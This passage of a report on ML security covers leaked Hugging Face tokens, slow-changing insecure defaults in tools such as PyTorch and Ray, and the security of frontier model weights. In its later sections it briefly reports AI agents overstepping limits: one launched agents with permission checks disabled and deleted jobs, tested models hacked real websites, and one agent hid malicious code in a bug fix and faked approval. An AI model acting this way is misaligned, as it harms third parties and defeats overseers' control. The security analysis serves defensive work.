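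An attacker with one of these tokens could have uploaded a malicious file to a well-known publisher's real account, and users could not have detected it by checking the account name. Lasso could also change 14 datasets, each downloaded tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month, so an attacker could have tampered with the data that other people used to train models.

The tokens also exposed private weights, because anyone who can read a private repository can download its files. Lasso could reach more than 10,000 private models. Some of the tokens were an old type that Hugging Face had withdrawn. They could no longer change anything, but they could still read, and Lasso used one to download a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face closed this gap after Lasso reported it. A flaw in the hub itself can have a similar effect. Holmes reported in *Hugging Face Confronts a New Security Flaw;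 Creators Share Their AI Skepticism* that Wiz's researchers had gained access to customers' private models.

Meta, Google, Microsoft and many other token owners cancelled their tokens on the day Lasso contacted them. This stopped further use of the tokens, but it couldn't recover a model that someone had already downloaded. Lasso described no earlier misuse, and it's unclear whether anyone could have recognised it, because requests made with a stolen token look much like those of the researcher who owns it.

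The tokens leaked because researchers shared their code, which they had good reasons to do, and carelessly left the tokens in it. Lanyado thought the hub should help by constantly scanning for exposed tokens and either cancelling them or warning their owners. GitHub already cancelled some of its own tokens when people published them. Cancelling exposed tokens is a better remedy than asking researchers to be careful, since it still works when they forget.

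The problem persisted as companies grew richer and models more valuable. Wiz's 2025 *Exposure Report* found that 65% of 50 leading AI companies had leaked working credentials or other secrets on GitHub. Many of the secrets were in places that ordinary scans miss, including deleted copies of projects. Wiz sells tools for finding such secrets, so it has an interest in the result, but it checked that the secrets were real. One company's Hugging Face token gave access to about 1,000 private models, according to TechRepublic's *AI Giants Accidentally Leaking Secrets on GitHub*.

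### What leaked in 2025 and 2026

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed losing the weights of a private frontier model in 2025 or 2026. This is only moderately reassuring, because a theft can go unnoticed if the thief, unlike the LLaMA and Miqu leakers, doesn't publish the weights. The confirmed incidents involved access to models, source code or documents.

In 2025, an xAI employee left an API key in code on GitHub. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models, including an unreleased version of Grok. GitGuardian, a company that looks for exposed secrets, had alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. Anyone with the key could send prompts to the models but couldn't download their weights, so xAI could end the access by cancelling the key.

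Anthropic had two accidental leaks in March 2026. In the first, its web content management system made uploaded files public by default, exposing nearly 3,000 internal documents, some of them about an unreleased model (The Decoder, *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*). This was the same kind of insecure default as in Ray and older versions of Jupyter, but the software had no particular connection to machine learning research. Days later, Anthropic included about 500,000 lines of source code in a release of Claude Code, its programming tool. The company told Fortune (2026) that this was a packaging mistake caused by human error, and the leak did not include any model's weights.

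In *numbat*, an anonymous Hugging Face user called burner22 later described an upload as an unfinished checkpoint of Anthropic's next large model. Nobody has confirmed this, and the evidence offered is weak. burner22 argues that the model's name appears in the leaked Claude Code source and that the files are consistent with one another, but anyone could have read the source, and a forger could have made the files consistent. The repository includes Python code for loading the model, so people who load it to check whether it is real may be running a stranger's program.

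In May 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP stole from Mistral. The group had spread malware that collected developers' credentials, and Mistral confirmed that it had broken into a code management system. The group then offered to sell about five gigabytes of internal code for no more than $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mistral said the thieves had not reached its research and testing environments. The amount of data also suggests that they didn't take a large model, since five gigabytes holds only five billion weights even at one byte per weight.

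The closest parallel to LLaMA came in April 2026, when outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered to about 40 companies to help them strengthen their security before a wider release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the outsiders belonged to an online forum and used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. They located the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. A source told journalists about the access and gave them screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems.

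David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access. As with LLaMA, approving each organisation did little to control the people inside it. But Anthropic had kept the weights and only let its partners use the model, so it could cut off the outsiders once it knew which account they were using. The outsiders reportedly still had access when the news broke.

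## Why the defaults lasted and what changed them

The weight leaks came mostly from decisions about whom to trust, which no software update could have corrected. Insecure defaults should have been easier to fix, because a few maintainers could change each one for everybody. Some maintainers did so within weeks of a warning, but others took years.

### How long each default lasted

The table covers tools whose defaults let strangers run code or give commands. It leaves out Transformers and Diffusers, which ask for consent before running a repository's code, and SGLang, whose developers have been fixing individual flaws rather than changing one setting. The last four rows, on NumPy and the general-purpose databases MongoDB, Redis and Elasticsearch, are for comparison.

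| Tool | Original assumption | First prominent public warning | First documented abuse | Default changed | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch (torch.load) | Users load files from people they trust | 2021 | 2022 | January 2025 | About 4 |
| Datasets (loading scripts) | People who publish datasets are honest | 2024 | 2024 | By July 2025 | About 1 |
| Jupyter Notebook | One person uses the server on their own computer | January 2017 | March 2021 | December 2016 | None |
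| Ray | The cluster is on a private network | November 2023 | February 2024 | Late 2026 for clusters on one machine; version 2.61 for the rest | About 3 or more |
| TorchServe (management address) | Only the owner's machine can connect | October 2023 | None known | October 2023 | None |
| Ollama (no login) | Only the owner's machine can connect | September 2025 | Spring 2026 | Not changed | Over 1 so far |
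| NumPy | Data files come from trusted sources | January 2019 | None known | April 2019 | 0.3 |
| MongoDB | A firewall keeps strangers out | Early 2015 | December 2016 | Late 2017 | Almost 3 |
| Redis | Only trusted machines can connect | Late 2015 | December 2015 | By July 2017 | Under 2 |
| Elasticsearch | The database is a local trial | Early 2017 | Early 2017 | Early 2022 | About 5 |

The delay is the time from the first prominent warning about the tool's default to the first release with a safer one. Private reports don't count as warnings. The abuse column gives the earliest incident with a published date, though earlier ones may well exist. For Datasets, both dates refer to *Models Are Codes*. That study is one of several behind the discovery of poisoned dataset scripts on Hugging Face, which Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) recount in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine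 Learning Models*. MongoDB's warning came from Saarland University, which found about 40,000 open servers roughly two years before the attacks of early 2017, according to Severalnines' *Secure MongoDB and Protect Yourself*. For Elasticsearch, the attacks themselves were the first prominent warning.

Some of these delays change substantially if other dates are used. People had publicised pickle's dangers since 2011, as Kellas and colleagues note, but PyTorch did not exist then. PyTorch's delay falls to about two years if counted from the first malicious uploads in 2022. Ray's grows to more than four years if counted from the first report to Protect AI in July 2022, and shrinks to two if counted only to November 2025, when users could first turn on a login. MongoDB's may disappear. Kadlec (2017), in *The MongoDB hack and the importance of secure defaults*, points out that version 2.6 already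 came with a settings file that limited connections to the same machine. Jupyter's "none" means only that its developers acted before outsiders complained loudly, since people had been running notebooks without a login for years.

The table covers only ten tools, most of them included because something went wrong, so it can't support a fine ranking. But nothing in it suggests that machine learning maintainers were slower than database makers to change insecure defaults, and Elasticsearch took the longest of all.

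### The cost of breaking old files

NumPy's developers faced almost the same problem as PyTorch's and dealt with it in three months. Loading a saved array could unpickle objects from an untrusted source, and TuxCare's *CVE-2019-6446* (2019) dates the CVE entry to January 2019. Third parties disputed the entry because people may legitimately load such objects from trusted sources, according to Launchpad's *CVE 2019-6446*. PyTorch's maintainers later made much the same argument. NumPy's developers changed the default anyway. They described the change as "backwards incompatible", though Harris listed it as a bug fix in *NumPy 1.16.3 release*.

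Changing the default would probably break less in NumPy than in PyTorch. NumPy's new default affected only arrays of general Python objects, and ordinary arrays of numbers loaded as before. In PyTorch, even a plain table of weights was saved as a pickle, so the developers had to write a restricted loader first. That explains the delay up to November 2022, but the loader then stayed off by default for two more years, when the remaining obstacle was other people's files.

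Digregorio and colleagues argue that maintainers often put compatibility ahead of security to preserve reproducibility and collaboration, the research norms that Sonnenburg and colleagues had campaigned for. A result is hard to check if the model behind it no longer loads. For example, Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, has a setting called safe_mode that restricts code in model files, but until version 3.11.3 the setting silently had no effect when a user opened a file in the library's older format. Digregorio and colleagues also found that versions of Keras from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases, so fixes reach many users late.

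Safetensors spread slowly even though it was a free replacement for pickle. In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) followed 1,032 model repositories that predated safetensors and were still active in 2024. Of the 418 changes that added a safetensors file, 95.7% came from Hugging Face's conversion tool, which makes a converted copy and asks the repository's owner to accept it. Nearly all the repositories kept their old PyTorch files too. In a much larger set of the tool's requests, owners had accepted 13.9% and left 83.5% unanswered.

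Anyone can request a conversion of any public model, and many owners never asked for one, which explains some of that silence. The few owners who discussed the conversion mostly wanted to check that the new file worked, and some reported files that crashed or models that performed worse. Casey and colleagues found that owners' acceptance of conversions rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

Jupyter's developers had an easier job because their token requires no extra work from people using their own computer, whereas Ray's token has to reach every machine in a cluster. According to Ray's documentation, under the partial default in version 2.59, a second machine can fail to join a protected cluster because it ignores its copy of the token unless the owner changes a setting. Across these cases, how long developers took to change a default seems to depend more on how much legitimate work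 the change would interrupt than on how dangerous the default was.

### Who pays for an open default

When a safer default stops users' files from loading, maintainers hear about it quickly. They seldom hear from users whose servers have been hijacked to mine cryptocurrency, and they don't pay the resulting electricity bills. Even conscientious maintainers therefore have a reason to put off the change.

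Companies that run their own software for customers have more to lose, and they protected those customers sooner. In the 2023 post that defended Ray's missing login, Anyscale said it had already protected its hosted customers against the other four reported flaws. Users of the free version had to install the upgrade themselves. After a wave of attacks on open databases, Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, wrote that its cloud customers had security features they could not turn off, while people who ran their own copies had to turn those features on.

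Elastic also had a commercial reason for the difference. Security was a paid extra before version 6.8, according to Opster's *Elasticsearch X Pack Basic Security Is Off*. Elastic later made it free and, in version 8.0, turned it on for everyone with what it called "next-to-zero configuration effort". A kinder explanation for the long delay is that a cloud service can hand out passwords automatically, which was harder to arrange on customers' own machines. Both explanations are probably partly right.

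Bad publicity can make a software maker share some of the harm its users suffer. MongoDB announced its stricter default in 2017, the same year criminals held thousands of its users' databases to ransom. Co-founder Eliot Horowitz told The Next Web that the database would accept connections only from its own machine until the owner explicitly allowed others (*MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default*, 2017).

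### Warnings in place of protection

MongoDB's makers had been open about the risk. Zeidenstein (2017), writing on an IBM blog during the attacks, noted that the company had encouraged users to read its security manual. Anyscale likewise relied on its documentation when it disputed the CVE about Ray's missing login. Adding a warning takes maintainers almost no effort and breaks nobody's scripts.

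But many practitioners evidently don't have such warnings in mind. Digregorio and colleagues showed short loading scripts to 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them that the survey was about security. One script loaded a PyTorch model with the restriction off, so the file could run any code. Only 28 people raised that danger, and the average comfort rating was 5.9 out of 10. A Keras script with safe_mode switched off was about as dangerous, but 44 people raised the danger there because the setting's name made it obvious.

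A reassuring name can mislead users when a protection is on, even though an alarming one helps when it is off. Of the 53 people surveyed, 44 worried about code execution with safe_mode off, but only eight did with it on, although the researchers had found several ways around it. Google's security team told the researchers that it did not consider safe_mode reliable enough to count as a security boundary. The survey was small and recruited people through social media and personal contacts, so the figures are rough, but the drop is too large to put down to chance.

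### Each layer relied on another

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes a circle of trust in which users rely on a hub's reputation and default settings, the hub relies on contributors to publish safe code, and contributors rely on the hub to isolate and check what they upload. The researchers proposed this model of the risk without measuring it, but it fits the cases well. Ray's developers relied on a firewall that some cloud templates opened, and vulnerability scanners relied on a catalogue that marked Ray's missing login as disputed.

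Digregorio and colleagues tested Hugging Face's scanners, with the company's permission, by uploading malicious files in Skops, a format that Hugging Face had introduced as a safer way to share models from the scikit-learn library. None of the hub's scanners supported the format. One reported "No issue" for two files that could run code on the user's machine, another reported "not a model", and the hub labelled both files "Safe". In the survey, 39 of the 53 practitioners said they would be more comfortable loading models from a hub with scanners.

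A digital signature could show users who made a change to a model, though not whether the change was harmless. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. Outsiders would have struggled to verify even those, because Hugging Face did not publish the necessary keys, according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024). The researchers had to use the hub's own web page instead, so users who wanted an independent check still had to trust the hub.

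### Databases with the same problem

Research culture wasn't necessary to produce open defaults, since software from elsewhere had them too. Just before Christmas 2016, criminals began copying and deleting open MongoDB databases and demanding payment in Bitcoin. Kadlec reported that they had hit more than 28,000 by 10 January and that at least 20 companies had apparently paid. Kroll put the data lost from MongoDB and Elasticsearch at more than 200 terabytes, and some victims paid and got nothing back. In the later Meow campaign, attackers overwrote open Elasticsearch databases without asking for money, according to iTnews' *New Meow bot attacks open ElasticSearch instances*. Aqua Security linked that campaign to attacks launched from its decoy notebook.

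The databases became exposed in much the same way as notebooks and clusters. MongoDB's default was bad practice but, according to Paganini's *MongoDB improves security amid new wave of ransom-attacks* (2017), "not necessarily a significant risk" behind the firewall of a traditional data centre. Then people moved to rented machines. Redis's creator Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, describes users who install Redis in the cloud, find that they can't reach it, and open the port to everyone. Elastic's *Getting started with security enabled by default in three easy steps* (2021) describes the usual pattern as a successful trial, run on a local network with sample data, that becomes a live system before anyone thinks about security. A graduate student's notebook could become exposed in either way.

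The attacks came once computing power was worth stealing. Intruders used to look around an open Redis server and leave, antirez recalls, until cryptocurrency mining gave them "the best of the reasons: money". This does not explain why the maintainers left out a login.

Redis also shows how much a better default can achieve. Late in 2015, antirez published an attack on his own software to show that nobody should expose it to the internet, and Haber (2015), in *3 Critical Points about Security*, linked a rise in reported break-ins to that post. To make amends, antirez wrote "protected mode", which refuses connections from other machines until the owner sets a password or makes another deliberate choice. The refusal message explains the risk and the alternatives. He later learned that some ready-made machine images removed the protection during installation, so their users never saw the explanation.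 gimdonghui's patch had the same effect on users of a speech library when it turned off PyTorch's restriction.

Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020) counted about 103,000 Redis servers on the internet. Around 75% required a password and 9% were in protected mode, but more than 13,000 still answered unauthenticated requests for information. By then, antirez had concluded that safe defaults that users can easily switch off reduce incidents but don't make them rare. That seems right for Redis and is probably a fair expectation for Ray.

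### What research culture explains

Research culture at most passed on the habit of relying on private networks for protection. Ray came from a university laboratory, and its developers may have relied on private networks because laboratories have them, but the creator of the Redis database made the same assumption without a laboratory. A developer of ordinary web software could have made every one of Ray's early choices. The fact that attackers used an open default in a research group's tool is therefore not enough to show that research culture was to blame.

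Machine learning research culture also passed on pickle, which came from Python. Jupyter is a harder case because it grew out of scientific computing, where people also share work freely. If "research culture" includes all of science, Jupyter counts as an example, but an awkward one, since its developers were among the quickest to add a login. NumPy's developers were also among the quickest to restrict pickle. Scientific software projects could evidently change an insecure default promptly when they decided to.

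Research culture gives a much better explanation of why people open so many strangers' files. Siddiq and colleagues examined about 45,000 repositories on five model hubs where people had uploaded their own code along with the model. Nothing similar happened with the three databases, whose users exposed their own servers. Researchers downloaded other people's programs because trying each other's new work is part of the job, and dataset loading scripts and trust_remote_code exist to let them do so. Their need to reopen old work also helps explain why pickle lasted after a safer format was available.

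Research norms encouraged developers to borrow code, which partly explains ShadowMQ, and put the LLaMA files in many hands, which partly explains the leak. Other incidents had little or nothing to do with these norms. TorchServe's misdocumented management address and the account error at Hugging Face could have occurred at any software company. Many owners of open Ollama servers seem to be hobbyists or small businesses. The people who ran the fake Privacy Filter script fell for a trick that works on any download site. Commercial haste could plausibly explain TorchServe and NVIDIA's NemoClaw, but nobody has published evidence of what their developers were thinking.

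### What openness contributed

Open code also helped people find and fix these problems. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops by reading the published source. The Skops maintainers worked with them on the repairs and adopted a fix the researchers had proposed. Oligo's researchers recognised ShadowMQ because they could compare one project's files with another's. Because the hubs are public, people can count how many models still use pickle, which would be much harder if companies exchanged models privately.

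Making the code public was not enough to secure safe_mode. Anyone could read it, but nobody had registered a CVE for the feature before Digregorio and colleagues examined it. Attackers can read the code too, and the researchers published working demonstrations of the flaws with their findings. They had reported the flaws to the maintainers first, so users who upgraded had a chance to be protected.

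Safetensors came from the same community that had made pickle the usual way to share models. Hugging Face, which created safetensors, also built the tool that offered converted copies to the owners of about 35,000 repositories. In February 2024, researchers at HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack this conversion service because, at the time, it used torch.load to open the files it was converting.

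Some users adopted safetensors for reasons unrelated to security. In one discussion that Casey and colleagues collected, someone asked why anyone should bother with the new format. Another developer replied that the main reason was much faster loading, rather than security.

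## What the history implies for frontier model weights

Most victims of insecure defaults lost computing time or passwords, which they could replace. A company that trains a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given time, could have its weights stolen and would be unable to get them back. The history of research tools helps in judging that danger only if these companies make the same kinds of mistakes as the researchers who left their servers open. Its relevance also depends on whether a thief who wants one particular model would behave like criminals who wanted any fast processor.

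### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, provides the most widely used scale for weight protection. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The report sorts attackers into five groups by skill and resources, then describes the security needed to stop each.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protections |
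|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through restricted software, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
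| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage cut off from all outside networks, eight independent layers |

Each level also includes the protections of the levels below it. RAND offers these lists as benchmarks rather than a formal standard, so a rating is an expert's judgement.

RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Many resemble the cases of the past decade. A thief might run code on a company's machines, use an exposed credential, find a badly configured system or a less protected copy of the weights, or exploit a flaw in machine learning software. Other methods, such as blackmailing an employee, getting an accomplice hired or breaking in with weapons, have no parallel in the history of research tools. RAND warns that strong protection against one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one route.

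The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 protections would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026) says in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper about the rating. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. Anne Neuberger,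 a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. RAND thanked Neuberger, among other experts, for helping with its 2024 report, so her view is not wholly independent of that report.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint, since an outsider can't see most of a company's defences and may rate them too low. The rating could also be too high, because an outsider can't see weaknesses such as a forgotten server or an unmonitored employee. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

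Anthropic's own documents support the rating on one important point. Since May 2025, the company has kept its most capable models under ASL-3 protections, a category in its own policy that is separate from RAND's SL3. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said these protections are not meant to stop certain attackers, including state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders".

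Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders broadly, as those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer with a grievance could qualify, and RAND's SL3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees. Anthropic's stated aim therefore falls short of SL3, regardless of what an assessor might find inside the company. Its policy used to exclude only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic (2026) records that it widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it released its first model under ASL-3.

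Anthropic's August 2026 risk report kept the same limits. According to a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of attacks. Yet thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's policy recommends that the industry protect weights even against a developer's own chief executive, and that it names RAND's SL4. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this recommendation, but it doesn't meet it.

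### Published protections and plans

Anthropic describes ten protections for its weights. A second employee must approve access. Staff computers run only approved software, and only approved devices can log in to the systems that hold weights. People with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The systems reject sensitive requests from unapproved network locations, even with a valid credential. That last rule would make a token copied from public code much less useful to a stranger.

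These rules follow Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe principle, but it is harder to judge how well they work. The August report attached caveats to six of the ten but withheld the caveats from the public, and ai.rud.is notes that the report doesn't identify which six. The secrecy is reasonable because a list of weaknesses would help a thief, but outsiders can't verify much of the protection.

In its safety roadmap, Anthropic promises a "major hardening" of its internal systems by 1 July 2027. In the same document, it says AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, the company will have its most valuable models for some months before it finishes protecting them. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, which RAND requires for SL5, would be practical within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes of these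 networks to measure how much they slowed research, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

Anthropic has also slowed down slightly, with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announcing on 30 November that the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) links to EconoTimes' report of the delay, which runs until at least January 2027. Six weeks is enough to fix known faults but too short for the data centre changes that SL4 may require, and the hardening programme will continue for months after training resumes.

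OpenAI's recent measures are mainly about containing its own models. It held back its largest planned training run after the events that led to the Hugging Face breach, according to a letter to Anthropic from US congressman Casar. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said its frontier training now runs without live internet access. This should also make it harder for a thief to send weights out of a training cluster, but it doesn't protect the copies that answer customers' requests.

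The US government has so far relied mostly on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines implement an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. An auditor who could inspect internal systems would answer Anthropic's objection to RAND's ratings, if the audit covers weight security.

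In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments class the unauthorised copying of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. Such a rule could make companies take theft more seriously, but they can act only on thefts they detect.

### Reasons to expect the same mistakes

Frontier developers use some of the same software as everyone else. SGLang's developers name xAI as a user, Meta built Llama Stack and helped maintain TorchServe, and OpenAI publishes open-weight models on Hugging Face. Anthropic has described plans to scan all outside software packages, without naming them. This does not show that anyone's private weights are exposed. Outsiders cannot reach a serving framework behind a working firewall, and a company may have changed any of the framework's defaults.

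Shared software matters more once an attacker is inside the network. At ByteDance, an intern reportedly sabotaged training on a large cluster by putting code into checkpoints. A thief with the same access could have used the same method. RAND recommends that, from SL3 upwards, code that handles the weights should include as little outside code as possible, which is difficult for a company that builds on large open frameworks. However, RAND's experts agreed that they were very unsure how feasible attacks through machine learning software were.

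Staff may also bring habits from open research. An incident in Anthropic's August report looks much like the earlier cases. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off. The company's monitoring covered neither the employee nor the agents. One agent deleted many jobs, apparently by mistake, and Anthropic learned of the problem from the damage.

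The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this, though its monitoring still has gaps on such clusters. Somebody had turned off a protection, presumably for convenience, and the setting stayed in place after circumstances changed, as happened with old Jupyter and Ray installations. The incident shows that a frontier company with a security team can make this mistake. It is weak evidence about research culture, because leftover settings cause trouble in every industry.

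A second, longer incident ran from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal traffic switched off Anthropic's biological weapons filters for outside contractors who rated its models' answers. The filters were off for 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting also stopped the company from recording what the filters would have caught, which made the problem harder to notice. The incident put no weights at risk, but a similar mistake in monitoring access to weights could go unnoticed for just as long.

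Another worry is how many people and programs need access to a model. Researchers adjust it, engineers make it faster, and other programs test it and serve it to customers. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the company cut authorised access to perhaps a few dozen people or fewer. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

RAND suggests a way to reduce the conflict. Most people who use a model don't need to read the whole weight file, so the company can give them a narrow interface that runs the model without letting them copy it. Anthropic planned research tools of this kind in 2024. With such tools, far fewer people may be able to steal the weights than work with them. This requires that nobody can bypass the interface, however, and Anthropic's broad exclusion of insiders suggests that the company does not yet rely on its own tools to stop them.

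The most serious concern is that the makers of several research tools changed a default only after they saw abuse. A state that steals weights has strong reason to hide the theft, unlike a cryptocurrency miner or the person who leaked LLaMA. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before discovery. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the great majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company could lose its weights through an insecure setting and keep the setting because it saw no sign of theft.

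Recent failures to notice other problems make this more plausible. In April 2026, contractors obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out, so it must have been unaware for nearly all of that time. During tests, a mistake gave Anthropic's models internet access 141,006 times. The models hacked real websites in three incidents, which Anthropic noticed only in a later review, as thezvi (2026) complains in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Casar cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams saw unauthorised communication by its models in late May but did not escalate it.

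These examples probably make detection look worse than it is. Companies rarely publish the attempts they stop, and they may watch their weights more closely than they watch a test environment. Some maintainers also changed their defaults before any known attack, as NumPy's developers did within months of a warning.

### Reasons to expect something different

Users of PyTorch and Ray, not the maintainers, bore the losses from their break-ins. A frontier company would lose a valuable asset of its own if its weights were stolen, so it has a much stronger reason to prevent theft. Anyscale and Elastic likewise protected their own hosted customers first.

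But the company would bear only part of the loss. Suppose a theft would cost it $5 billion in lost business and cost everyone else $50 billion through cyberattacks and other misuse. A protection that lowers the chance of theft by two percentage points is then worth $100 million to the company and $1.1 billion to society. If it also costs the company $500 million in delayed research, the company will do without it, although society would gain. These figures are invented, but the problem arises wherever outsiders would suffer much of the harm. RAND expects SL4 to require significant sacrifices of productivity and convenience, which a company competing with rivals will feel immediately. Neuberger saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks and what they spend on security.

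Frontier companies also have specialists and protections that a graduate student with a rented server does not. The lower levels of RAND's scale are probably routine for them. In a 2026 report on protecting research ideas, RAND wrote that its lower-level measures closely match industry practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing".

Limits on outgoing data are the protection that differs most from anything in the earlier cases. They slow down theft, because the time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the connection speed. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in a little over two days at 10 megabytes a second, but would need about 230 days at 100 kilobytes a second, which would give the company many more chances to notice.

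The limit must be high enough to let legitimate traffic through. A service that sends out a million tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at about four bytes each, needs 4 megabytes a second. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of that traffic would need about 19 months. Quantising the model to a quarter of its size first, with some loss of quality, would cut this to about five months, by which time the company might have released a better model.

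A limit on data transfer can work very well on a connection that carries only text, but it helps less on the fast connections a company uses to move models between its own data centres. Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies, according to ai.rud.is. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and cheap and others considering them ineffective and harmful to ordinary work.

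Most past attackers were opportunists who took over whichever open servers they found, usually for computing power. A frontier company is unlikely to leave its best model on an open server, so the number of hijacked Ray clusters is a poor guide to the chance that someone will steal Claude or GPT. But a thief who wants one company's weights will study that company, try many routes and wait, so protections that would have stopped every ShadowRay attacker might not be enough.

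AI agents are making that kind of persistence easier. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July kept searching for particular files through thousands of failed actions. Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with internet access and without the models' normal safeguards. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets. ai.rud.is describes the most serious attempt, in which an agent hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to make it look as though someone else had approved the change.

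The agent picked the wrong project, and the institute had removed safeguards that ordinary users face. Still, the attack relied on the trust between strangers that makes open-source software possible, and a frontier company that downloads such software could eventually be the victim. The history of research tools is a better guide to how a theft might begin than to how likely one is. Exposed credentials, old settings and systems exempt from monitoring recur at companies of every kind, but counts of past attacks don't measure how hard a state will try to steal model weights.

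### What a thief would gain

The value of stolen weights depends on what the thief could get without stealing, such as open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka calculated on 3 December 2026, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that the best of these trailed the best public closed models by about three months. The gap may be smaller still. In one blogger's opinion, published on ai.rud.is, the open-weight GLM 5.3 is as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5. If a three-month gap is typical, a thief who takes a newly released model loses most of the advantage in about that time.

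This weakens the argument that a theft is uniquely bad because nobody can undo it, since the stolen model's lead over freely available models is temporary. However, three months can matter a great deal in a cyber campaign, and the gap for a particular skill can differ from that average. In October, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

A thief inside the company might also find unreleased models. Anthropic's August report disclosed Model 2, which the company keeps for internal use. By thezvi's estimate, it was only about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5 on a general index of ability, but it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. If a company holds a model back for three months and open models need three more to catch up, the thief's lead over open models is six months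 instead of three. A state could use that lead to speed up its own AI research, and would still benefit after the stolen model was outdated.

Rivals can also learn from a model through distillation, which means collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that AI companies based in China were doing this to American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Distillation is cheaper and less risky than theft because it requires only accounts, not a break-in.

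It also yields less. The new model learns only what the answers reveal, and its developer still has to pay for training. Anthropic rewrites or shortens some of the reasoning its models show, to make copying harder. In its tests, models trained on the altered text improved less at programming and hacking than models trained on the original, though the results for biology were mixed. The company describes these defences as "not yet highly robust". Someone with the weights gets all of the model's abilities at once, can train away its refusals, and can run it where its maker can't monitor it. Running the model costs little compared with training it. RAND put the cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

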